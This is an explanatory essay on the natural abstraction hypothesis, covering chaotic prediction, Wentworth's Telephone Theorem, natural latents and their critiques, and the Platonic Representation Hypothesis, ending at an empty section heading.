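# Natural abstractions and the long-run prediction of chaotic systems

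## The question and the basic terms

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that, for most systems, a few high-level quantities capture everything that matters at a distance, and that very different minds, human or artificial, will arrive at roughly the same quantities. Some critics accept that such summaries exist but doubt that they help predict where a chaotic system will end up. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state typically grow into large ones.

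A gas in a sealed, insulated box is the most favorable case for the hypothesis. A litre of ordinary air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody can predict the path of any one of them beyond a short series of collisions. Yet the ideal gas law, $P = NkT/V$, gives the pressure on the walls from the number of molecules $N$, the temperature $T$ and the volume $V$, where $k$ is a constant. As long as the box stays sealed and insulated, the same three numbers will give the pressure next month.

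Rain over a particular town on an afternoon a month from now is as high-level a fact as the pressure of a gas, and people can recognise it without knowing about molecules. But a forecaster can do little better than quote how often it rains there at that time of year. So a quantity can be high-level and still be hard to forecast. What else does a quantity need to be predictable, and how much of what people care about is as predictable as gas pressure?

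The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave part of an answer in 1985, which *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) takes as its starting point. Jaynes argued that if a large-scale phenomenon is reproducible, then any microscopic detail the experimenter failed to reproduce must be irrelevant to predicting it. Each time someone fills the box, the molecules start in different places but the pressure comes out the same, so their starting places do not matter for predicting the pressure. Jaynes's principle applies only to reproducible phenomena. Recreating the same season does not bring back the same wet afternoon, so the principle cannot be used to identify which details matter for predicting that afternoon.

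John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The objection comes from Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, and has reached AI safety readers largely through Remmelt Ellen, a coordinator of the training programme AI Safety Camp. People concerned with AI care whether the hypothesis holds because human goals are about trees and people rather than quantum states. If any capable AI arrives at the human concept of a person, a goal stated in that concept might survive when the AI replaces its model of the world with a better one.

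Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, argues that no method of control can safely contain the effects of self-sufficient learning machines on the world. The limits of abstraction are one step in that argument. The research group AI Impacts lists other AI safety arguments that chaos might affect, including one about how far AI could exceed human ability. Chaos might matter there because a limit on forecasting that comes from the system itself would apply to a forecaster of any intelligence. The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review's catalogue of safety research puts the number of people working on the natural abstraction hypothesis at the equivalent of one to ten full-time.

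### States and summaries

The microstate of a system is its complete low-level state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) describes the microstate of a gas of $n$ molecules as a list of $6n$ numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. Describing the microstate of a litre of air therefore takes about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers.

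A high-level summary is a function $M(x)$ that takes a microstate $x$ and returns far fewer numbers than are needed to specify $x$. Temperature is one such function. A great many microstates share the same value of the summary. For example, swapping two identical molecules gives a different microstate with the same temperature.

Ten coins on a table are a simple example of a system. A microstate is the list of all ten faces, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible microstates. The summary is the number of heads, which has eleven possible values. Exactly 252 of the microstates have five heads.

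Philosophers say that the summary supervenes on the microstate, meaning that the summary cannot change unless the microstate does. This dependence holds at a single instant. It does not imply that the summary now determines the summary later, because two microstates with the same summary today may have different summaries tomorrow. Suppose the summary is the number of heads among ten coins, and at the next tick of a clock every coin takes the face of the leftmost coin. Five heads then become either ten heads or ten tails, and the count of five does not indicate which. The rule is deterministic, but the outcome depends on the face of the leftmost coin, which the count omits. The example is a simplified illustration of one feature of chaos, the way a small-scale difference becomes a large-scale one, but it is not itself chaotic.

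### Measuring what a summary carries

Someone who knows only the summary has to work with a probability distribution over states, which assigns each state $x$ a number $p(x) \ge 0$, with $\sum_x p(x) = 1$. For example, someone who knows only that five of the ten coins show heads would reasonably give each of the 252 possible arrangements a probability of 1/252.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a distribution contains:

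$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Entropy and information are measured in bits, and ruling out half of the probability provides exactly one bit of information. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* gives the example of drawing marbles from an urn. Four equally likely colours give 2 bits per draw, but if the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits because the draw is easier to guess. Ten fair coins have an entropy of 10 bits. Learning that exactly five are heads leaves 252 equally likely arrangements, which have an entropy of about 8 bits, so the count removes only about 2 bits.

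Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it is the same in both directions. If the ten coins are thrown at random and the rule is then applied, the face of the leftmost coin shares a full bit with the final outcome, but the initial count of heads shares only about 0.08 of a bit. A count of nine would make a final outcome of ten heads likely, but counts near five are far more common and barely help predict the outcome.

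Two fair coins lie hidden under two cups. A reliable friend looks under both and reports only that they match. Before the report there were four equally likely possibilities, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Now there are two (both heads or both tails), or 1 bit, so the report supplied one bit of information about the pair. It supplied none about either coin alone, since each is still equally likely to be heads or tails. All of the information concerns the relation between the coins, so someone who has heard the report can lift one cup and know what is under the other.

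The figure of exactly zero depends on the coins being fair. If an urn's marbles are half blue, a quarter grey, an eighth green and an eighth yellow, learning that two draws have the same colour rules out outcomes with a total probability of 21/32, which gives about 1.5 bits of information. It also raises the probability that the first marble is blue from 1/2 to 8/11. Temperature is more like the marbles than the coins, because it indicates roughly how fast a molecule is likely to be moving, though not its position or direction. A summary can carry information even if it leaves every part undetermined, but showing that it carries information does not show that the information is about the part someone asked about.

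Two variables are conditionally independent given a third when, once the third is known, neither helps in guessing the other:

$$p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\, p(y \mid z)$$

Two thermometers on opposite walls of a room tend to rise and fall together. But if we already know the room's true temperature, and the thermometers' errors have no common source, one reading doesn't help us guess the other. Wentworth builds the natural abstraction hypothesis on this idea, called conditional independence. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* uses the example of a resistor in an electronic circuit. Given the resistor's high-level behaviour, $V = IR$, the motions of its molecules are independent of the motions in some far-off part of the circuit. Learning a third variable can also create a dependence. For example, two hidden coins are independent until we learn that they match, after which seeing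 one tells us the other.

### Four things a summary might be for

Whether a summary is good depends on the questions it is used to answer. In *What is Abstraction?* (2019), Wentworth starts with a detailed model and a set of "queries", keeps exactly the information relevant to those queries, and discards the rest. The answers are probabilities. Wentworth notes that if the queries can be chosen afterwards to fit the summary, anything counts as an abstraction of anything. A natural abstraction therefore has to answer a large class of queries that all need roughly the same information.

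The dispute over chaos mixes together four kinds of query, and the ten coins are enough to pull them apart.

Describing an outcome means computing $M(x_t)$ once time $t$ arrives. For example, someone looks at the table after the tick and says "ten heads". This description is accurate and compact, and it requires no prediction.

Forecasting the exact path means predicting what this particular table will do and, for a system that runs longer, what it will do at every step. This is impossible from a count of five, even for someone who knows the rule and has unlimited computing power, because the count does not specify the face that determines the outcome.

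Forecasting the distribution means stating $P(M(x_t) \mid M(x_0))$, the probabilities of the later summary given the present one. In the coin example, the count of heads is enough for this. If $k$ of the ten coins show heads and we know nothing else, the chance of ending with ten heads is $k/10$. Across many tables that start with five heads in random positions, about half will end with all heads. A casino could use these odds to run a profitable game, even though it couldn't predict the result at the next table.

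Guiding intervention means knowing what would happen if somebody acted, which is $P(M(x_t) \mid M(x_0), do(a))$. The *do* is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable by hand rather than observing it, and Wentworth wants queries of this type in the set. Someone who knows the rule can put the leftmost coin heads up without first looking at it, and ten heads will follow, even though that person could not have forecast what the coins would have done if left alone. Forecasting is also possible without control, since astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot shift one by a second. The number of heads does not show that setting one particular coin is enough. A person who thought only in terms of that number, and had never noticed that the leftmost coin was special, could still get the same result by turning up all ten, with up to ten times the effort.

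Millidge gives a way to put numbers on these differences. Take the summary $a$, and let $m(a)$ be the distribution over microstates that has the highest entropy among those consistent with it, in other words the distribution that assumes nothing beyond the summary. The "leakiness" of the abstraction for a query $Q$ is then

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = D\big[\,Q(p(x)) \,\|\, Q(m(a))\,\big]$$

where $p(x)$ is the true distribution of the system and $D$ is a measure of mismatch between two distributions, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when they agree. Try it on a table with five heads whose leftmost coin is in fact heads. For the query "how many heads are there now?" the leak is zero. For "how will this table end up?" the true answer is ten heads with certainty, the answer from the summary is half and half, and the leak is one whole bit. For "how do tables with five heads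 end up?", taken over all 252 arrangements, the leak is zero again. Neither the summary nor the rule changed between the three queries.

The disagreement depends heavily on which task each side has in mind. Landry argues that abstractions capture chaotic outcomes only by classifying them after they occur, so a summary can describe an outcome but can't forecast the path to it. Wentworth's hypothesis is that the information relevant "far away" from a system, "in various senses", has few dimensions. This leaves open whether a summary should yield a path or only a set of probabilities. The two sides agree more about the physics than the tone of the exchange suggests. Wentworth also relies on chaos, which on his account destroys all the information about balls bouncing in a box except the energy, the number of balls and the volume. If the objection concerns exact paths, our inability to forecast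 next month's rain already supports it, and a defender of the hypothesis can concede the point without giving up much. Extending the objection to probabilities or steering would take a further argument, and those tasks are arguably the ones that matter to anyone worried about what an AI system might do to the world.

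## The natural abstraction hypothesis and natural latents

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims that need separate evidence: abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, all the information relevant "far away" fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

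Even if the world abstracts well, human concepts might not match its natural abstractions. In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader found the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, because human notions of justice probably depend on social instincts that could have evolved differently.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as closer to a mathematical one. To test the empirical claims, he proposed simulating a realistic system at a low level and computing the information one part gives about distant parts. He would then check whether that information is low-dimensional and whether a person would recognise it. For convergence, he proposed training a predictor in a simulated environment with known abstractions and looking for those abstractions inside the predictor. The eventual goal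 was an algorithm that anyone could run on an environment to list its abstractions.

### What counts as far away

Let $X$ be the detailed state of one part of the world and $Y$ the detailed state of another part, a long way off. A function $f$ keeps everything in $X$ that is relevant to $Y$ when

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

An abstraction of a system $X$, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary $f(X)$ that lets someone predict any far-away $Y$ as accurately as if they knew every detail of $X$. For example, the atoms in a gear can move in an enormous number of ways, but their effect on the far end of the gearbox depends on only one number, the gear's angle of rotation.

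"Far" means that many other variables lie in between, whether in space, in time or in a sequence of decisions. For example, a driver's choice of streets out of San Francisco barely affects the best streets to take in Los Angeles, except through the time of arrival. Wentworth claims in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that we can pick the parts so that the summaries have few dimensions. He doesn't claim this for every way of dividing the world, but he thinks something like it must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

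Which information about an object is relevant far away also depends on what else exists. Wentworth imagines a single tree remaining after the Earth is gone. Much of the tree's DNA sequence would predict nothing about anything distant. When there are forests of related trees, the same sequence predicts a good deal about the others, so it could be a natural abstraction. People had a concept of trees long before anyone could read DNA, and Wentworth thinks a mind can refer to an abstraction, and learn more about it, without knowing the whole summary.

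He also claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. If so, a person can learn the meaning of "snow" from a handful of examples, because they don't have to rule out thousands of nearly identical concepts. The equation above does not imply discreteness, because it only determines which information $f(X)$ must keep, and different sets of variables can contain the same information. For example, a gear's speed and temperature contain the same information as its speed and the product of the two.

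### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem (2021) treats influence at a distance like the children's game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and it usually comes out garbled. For example, a toaster's heat reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air, and each layer is a message to the next. The same applies over time, where the state of a gas at each moment is a message to the next moment.

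Let $M_0$ be the original state and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ the successive layers, where each layer depends on earlier ones only through the layer just before it. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain. No layer can contain more information about $M_0$ than the previous one did, since all of it had to come through there:

$$I(M_0; M_1) \ge I(M_0; M_2) \ge I(M_0; M_3) \ge \dots \ge 0$$

A sequence that never rises and cannot go below zero must approach a limit, so each step far enough along the chain loses almost nothing.

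Now compare two neighbouring layers at that stage. Once we know the later layer, the earlier one has almost nothing to add about $M_0$, so the two layers lead to the same probabilities for it. Write $f_n(M_n)$ for the distribution $P(M_0 \mid M_n)$. In the limit,

$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$$

with probability 1. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint, meaning a quantity that we could compute from either layer and that comes out the same both times. Since $f_n(M_n)$ includes everything that $M_n$ reveals about $M_0$, the constraint carries all the information that survives.

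Suppose the message is two random bits, and each player copies the first bit wrongly one time in ten but always copies the second correctly. After one player, the first bit retains 0.53 bits of information about the original. After ten players it retains about 0.008 bits, and the amount approaches zero as the chain gets longer. The second bit is preserved in full however long the chain is. In a sealed box of gas, the positions of the molecules behave like the first bit and the energy behaves like the second.

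The argument only works if each layer is complete. If a player can ask for a repeat, or if someone wrote down the message at the start, that memory belongs in every layer. The constraint can also hold in the limit without holding exactly at any layer. Wentworth's example starts with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length, each with a small random error, and throws the original away. Then they cut two pieces to match each of those, and so on. No piece exactly matches the one it copies, but the average length changes less with each round because there are more errors to cancel out. The typical error in that average stays below the typical error of a single cut, no matter how many rounds there are.

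### Mediation and redundancy

The Telephone Theorem applies to a chain, and its conclusion is about an infinite limit. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) require neither a chain nor an infinite limit in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different hidden variables, called latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's latent is.

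Take two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent $\Lambda$. The mediation condition is that the parts are conditionally independent given the latent, so they share no information once we know it:

$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0$$

The redundancy condition is that each part determines the latent by itself:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Mediation means that it contains all the information the two parts share, and redundancy means that it contains nothing else. For two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is a natural latent to a good approximation. We could estimate it precisely from either chunk, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

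Few real cases are exact, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors, which they measure in bits:

$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} \qquad\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The mediation error is the information that the parts still share once we know the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we have seen one part.

Some pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two variables are independent given some quantity that can be computed with certainty from either one alone. Suppose $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a copy of its result that is wrong one time in ten. Only a constant can be computed with certainty from either variable, and knowing a constant does not make them independent. The obvious approximations are also poor. Using $X_1$ itself as the latent gives a redundancy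 error of 0.47 bits. Using a constant gives a mediation error of 0.53 bits, which is all the information the two variables share.

### Translating between agents

The main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine $\Lambda'$, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Neither latent needs to have both properties.

The exact case has a short proof. Fix a value of $\Lambda$. Now $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so any function of $X_1$ is independent of any function of $X_2$. But $\Lambda'$ is a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, so it must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so each value of $\Lambda$ allows just one value of $\Lambda'$. In the approximate case with two parts, the errors add up:

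$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent mediates between the two parts, meaning that it fully explains how they are related. By the theorem, Bob's latent then determines Alice's. Alice can conclude this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks.

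Conversely, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent Bob picks only if hers is natural. Bob could pick $X_1$ itself, because the two parts are trivially independent once we know one of them, so Alice's latent would have to be a function of $X_1$ alone. He could also pick $X_2$, so it would have to be a function of $X_2$ alone too. If both agents have natural latents over the same parts, each latent is a function of the other, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

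When only Alice's latent is natural, the guarantee holds in one direction, so Bob's model may include much that she has no concept for. The guarantee also depends on the agents agreeing about the probabilities of $X_1$ and $X_2$ and about the boundary between the two parts.

### A coin of unknown bias

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, a coin lands heads with some unknown probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Before she starts, she considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely.

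The bias mediates between the two batches exactly. If Carol knows that the coin lands heads 62% of the time, she expects 620 heads in the second batch, give or take about 15, whatever happened in the first. If she does not know the bias and sees 620 heads in the first batch, she also expects about 620 in the second, but give or take about 22.

Redundancy is only approximate. Carol can estimate the bias well from either batch, but the two estimates will differ slightly, and no finite number of flips can determine the bias exactly. The first batch gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second then adds about half a bit. Making both batches longer does not shrink that half bit, because the estimates become more precise but still differ at the finer scale.

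A coarser variable does better on redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell use the median of each batch, which for a coin is whichever face came up more often. The two batches have different medians less than 2% of the time, nearly always because the coin is close to fair. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The mediation error is zero, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose, but it is still small compared with the median's 1 bit of entropy.

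The median is not a natural latent because it fails to mediate between batches. If two batches both have a majority of heads, the sizes of those majorities may still be correlated. Rounding the bias to a few values gives a latent between the median and the exact bias. Coarser rounding reduces the redundancy error but increases the mediation error.

The parts also have to be large enough. One roll of a die with an unknown bias reveals almost nothing about that bias, so it cannot serve as a part. For 1,000 rolls, Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 as one part and the last 500 as the other. The error bound they prove also grows with the number of parts, which is another reason to group the rolls.

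### A system that forgets at two speeds

In their Markov chain example, the two parts are the same system at different times. Over some number of steps $T$, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same. The rest is approximately ergodic, meaning that after $T$ steps its probability distribution is close to its long-run distribution, wherever it started. The component that stays the same is then an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the state after $T$ steps.

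For example, suppose a particle is in one of two equally large chambers. At each step it jumps to a random spot in its chamber, except that once in a million steps, on average, it slips through a tiny hole into the other. After 1,000 steps, its position within the chamber is unrelated to where it began, but there is a 99.9% chance that it is in the original chamber. If we see only the later state, our uncertainty about the original chamber is about 0.011 bits, so the chamber is close to a perfect natural latent over this interval.

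After ten million steps, the particle's chamber no longer provides useful information about where the particle started, and the only latent left is a constant, even though the particle and the chambers are the same as before. Whether "which chamber" is a natural latent therefore depends on the time between the two observations, and anyone using it to predict the future has to specify that time.

### Early numerical tests

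Checking abstractability by computer takes so much computation that some approximation was necessary from the beginning. To calculate what $X$ reveals about a distant $Y$, a program may have to sum over every possible combination of values of the variables in between, and a hundred two-valued variables have about $10^{30}$ combinations. *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021) notes that the general problem is #P-hard, a class of counting problems that computer scientists believe are harder than the better-known NP-hard ones.

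Wentworth began with linear-Gaussian networks, in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus random noise that follows a bell curve. This reduces the calculations to standard matrix operations. He expected these networks to be a suitable approximation for many systems that change smoothly.

In a linear-Gaussian network, the covariances between two distant groups of variables show how many dimensions the groups share. These covariances form a matrix, with one group along the rows and the other along the columns. Its singular values measure the strength of the association along each independent direction. Two groups of 100 variables have 10,000 covariances between them, but if only one signal links the groups, only one singular value is above zero. One number computed from either group then summarises all the information that group contains about the other.

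Real networks have many small singular values, so how fast they fall matters. Rescaling each group so that its own variables are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 makes each singular value a correlation $\rho$, which contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits of shared information. A correlation of 0.9 contributes 1.2 bits and a correlation of 0.1 only 0.007 bits, so about 165 directions with a correlation of 0.1 would contribute as much as one with a correlation of 0.9.

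Wentworth got a proof of concept working for linear systems and hoped to extend it to chaotic ones by treating small regions as linear. By September 2021 he had concluded that this could not work. He found that to work out which information chaos destroys, he needed to know how trajectories that separate later return close to where they began. A linear approximation of a small region shows only how quickly nearby trajectories separate there. The linear tests therefore left out chaos, the mechanism he thought was responsible for most abstraction in practice. They also involved no people or trained predictors, so they could not test human-compatibility or convergence.

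Wentworth (2023), in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, considered the gravitational potential that one cluster of particles produces at the position of each particle in another cluster some distance away. A few numbers should describe this potential well, because outside a cluster it can be written as a series of terms that start with the cluster's total mass and shrink rapidly with distance. A cluster of 100 particles has 300 position coordinates, but at ten times the cluster's radius, nine numbers give its potential to about one part in a thousand. This is evidence for abstractability at a single moment. If the particles keep moving under gravity, their later positions can depend on details that those nine numbers leave out.

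### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the research on natural abstractions. They had discussed it with Wentworth beforehand, and he replied to their main criticisms, accepting more of them than he disputed.

Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that theorems about infinite limits do not cover most of the abstractions people use. The rotation of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, and by the end of the universe no trace of it will remain. An infinite limit would discard the gear's rotation along with the jiggling of its atoms. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. *Natural Latents* deals with this criticism better than with the others, because its theorems apply to two parts at any distance, with errors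 measured in bits. The critics also asked whether there are separate levels of abstraction at different distances or a smooth transition between them, and the theorems do not settle this.

The critics' point about encoding seems more serious for anyone who hopes to find human concepts inside an AI system. Information theory measures how much information a variable contains, not how hard that information is to extract. Their example is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, like those used in cryptography. Its output contains all the information in the original message, but nobody can read it. Wentworth agreed with this too and called it his main focus at the time. The 2025 theorem doesn't solve the problem, because it guarantees only that some function turns Bob's latent into Alice's, and it might be impossible for any computer to evaluate that function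 in the lifetime of the universe. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also argued that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a line or both to the right. We can work out the side from either particle's position, so that information is redundant. But physicists might describe the pair by its centre of mass and separation. If the separation is unrelated to the side, these two variables share no information, and the redundancy has disappeared.

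Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which strongly favours one way of dividing the world into parts, and that changing the description within one small region makes no difference. The critics were not fully persuaded, because a centre of mass is a reasonable thing to describe. The theorem in *Natural Latents* still assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on a division into parts. Locality makes this assumption plausible for gears and gases, but it is less clear what the local parts would be for a concept like debt.

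Another criticism was that no theorem supported the claim that summaries have few dimensions. Wentworth had described something close to this as basically proven. He later said that he had been overexcited and that intuitions from physics had led him to assume deterministic constraints must be low-dimensional. The 2025 paper does not prove the claim either. If $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, for instance, then all of $X_1$ is a natural latent, however many dimensions it has. The size of the summaries depends on the world, so researchers would have to measure it.

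The critics also wanted more precision. They supplied what they described as the first full formal proof of the Telephone Theorem, about a year and a half after Wentworth had announced it. Wentworth had also argued that abstractions should lead to the exponential family, a mathematically simple class of distributions, but he told the critics that his proof was wrong and that he put an 80% chance on the claim itself being false. He defended his informal style, saying that it is better to wait for the right formal framework than to add rigour to the wrong one. The 2025 paper gives complete proofs of its main theorems, which largely answers the complaint for this part of the work.

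Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that nearly two years had passed since the project's announcement without a major experiment, although Wentworth considered the hypothesis mainly empirical. He replied that he had run small checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments when they would help him find the right theory. *Natural Latents* contains a calculation about coins and no new experiment. It cites other people's work on neural networks as evidence of convergence. That work is a fair reason to take the question seriously, but it was not designed to test these definitions.

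### The resampling error

*Natural Latents* uses a strict form of redundancy, in which each part must nearly determine the latent. A looser form requires only that, given either part, the other adds almost no information about the latent. This allows the latent to be stochastic, with some randomness of its own. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that a stochastic latent can always be replaced by a deterministic one with little added error, and they thought they had a useful step towards a proof.

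In August 2025 they published it as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Start with a latent $\Lambda$ that approximately meets the looser condition. Then draw a new latent $\Lambda'$ using only $X_2$:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \Lambda'=\lambda) = P(x_1, x_2)\, P(\Lambda = \lambda \mid x_2)$$

Once $X_2$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $\Lambda'$, because $\Lambda'$ is drawn using only $X_2$. The claim was that $X_2$ also gives almost no further information about $\Lambda'$ once $X_1$ is known, with the error bounded in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This seems plausible, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ were assumed to contain nearly the same information about $\Lambda$.

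The proof was wrong. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed this in October, and Lorell (2025) published a replacement on the 31st of that month. The new proof measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average:

$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, A) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, A), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This measure never exceeds 1 bit, whereas the KL divergence is infinite if one distribution assigns zero probability to something that the other allows. Lorell's result also extends the original by showing that resampling approximately preserves mediation as well as redundancy.

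The repaired result, however, uses Jensen–Shannon errors, while most of the earlier theory uses KL errors. A small KL error implies a small Jensen–Shannon error, but the reverse is not true, so the new result does not restore the bound that Wentworth and Lorell first claimed and cannot be used directly in the older theorems. The translation theorem is unaffected, because its proof does not use resampling.

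A related question is whether the parts of a system always have a single best redundant variable, one that contains all the other information they redundantly share. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* offers a prize for settling whether an approximately deterministic variable of this kind always exists. Without such a result, the theory can identify a natural latent when one exists but gives less help in choosing an alternative when none does.

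### What the definition leaves out

Suppose every screen in a stadium shows the same colour, and an official picks each day's colour at random. Today's colour is an exact natural latent across the screens. Anyone can read it off a single screen, and the other screens then add no information. But knowing today's colour doesn't help predict tomorrow's.

A natural latent captures what the chosen parts share, and those parts may all belong to the same moment. Closure is a separate property, which a summary has if its future values can be predicted from its present value. In the discussion of the 2023 review, a physicist pointed out that predictability is often considered the most important practical feature of quantities such as temperature and pressure. One of the review's authors replied that, as he understood it, Wentworth was deliberately defining abstraction differently.

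The definition involves time only if we choose a later state as one of the parts, as with the particle in the two chambers. The natural latent can then include only information that lasts from the earlier time to the later one. For example, "it is raining" is close to a natural latent across the streets of a town on a wet afternoon, since a person on any street can tell, but it is not a natural latent between that afternoon's weather and the state of the atmosphere a month earlier.

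## Whether different minds settle on the same summaries

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem applies to agents whose latents already meet its conditions. It doesn't show whether minds with different senses, goals and designs would form such latents, so the claim that they converge needs separate arguments and evidence.

### Arguments for convergence

One argument is that limited memory forces minds to summarize. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, puts the degrees of freedom in an atom-by-atom description of an apple at about 10²⁵. A handful of variables, such as position and momentum, are often enough to track it. No brain could store that many numbers for each piece of fruit, and no optic nerve could transmit them, so anything that deals with apples has to compress the description. If this argument is sound, every finite mind uses summaries, but not necessarily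 the same ones. A greengrocer might remember an apple's variety and price, while a physicist might remember its mass and velocity.

Another argument is that good predictors have fewer ways to differ than bad ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) point out that fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks rules out more of them. They add that a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. But a large network can also fit the same data in more ways, so they also have to assume that networks favour simple solutions and that larger networks favour them more strongly. Together, these claims would establish convergence among networks that learn the same wide range of tasks. Huh and colleagues concede that a system with one narrow job could rely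 on a shortcut. A mind that learns in some other way might also lack the preference for simplicity.

The most general argument that different minds will settle on the same summaries is that they share the same physics. If, as Wentworth holds, chaos erases all but a few facts about a gas's starting state, then no mind can use the other facts to predict the gas's distant future. But a mind might still have no interest in the gas.

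Wentworth argues from the limit to convergence by considering how much computation reasoning takes. In the discussion of Alfred Harwood's post *Abstractions are not Natural*, he said that a mind could reason correctly at a low level, but this might take exponentially more computation. It could also use a summary that doesn't fit the world, which takes little computation but leads to wrong predictions. He claims that reasoning which is both efficient and correct uses the natural abstractions. If he is right, minds capable enough to pursue a wide range of goals should converge on these abstractions, while a weaker or more specialised mind might use only some of them.

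### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning, so researchers usually compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar embeddings in each one.

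They proved a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world of discrete events. Each event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, successful training and some mild conditions, its embeddings $f$ satisfy

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

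where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that two nearby observations are $x_a$ and $x_b$, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one observation in ten is of a puddle, but the figure rises to one in two near an observation of an umbrella. The ratio is then 5. Because pictures and descriptions match one to one, the ratio is also 5 for the corresponding words, so a network trained on text and a network trained on images end up with the same pattern of similarities.

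Colours give some support to this idea. When distances between colours are learned from how often the colours occur together in photographs, they roughly match the distances learned from text, and both resemble human perception. But most real descriptions don't match pictures one to one. "A red car" fits many photographs, and Huh and colleagues themselves give the example of a belief in freedom of speech, which is easy to write down but hard to photograph.

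Their experiments therefore matter more than the proof. They grouped 78 vision models by how well they performed on a standard set of tasks, and found that the better models resembled one another more closely than the weaker ones did. They then gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item $i$, they found the $k$ nearest neighbours in each network and measured how far the two sets overlapped:

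$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16, so the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours. By chance, they would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

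### How similarity scores mislead

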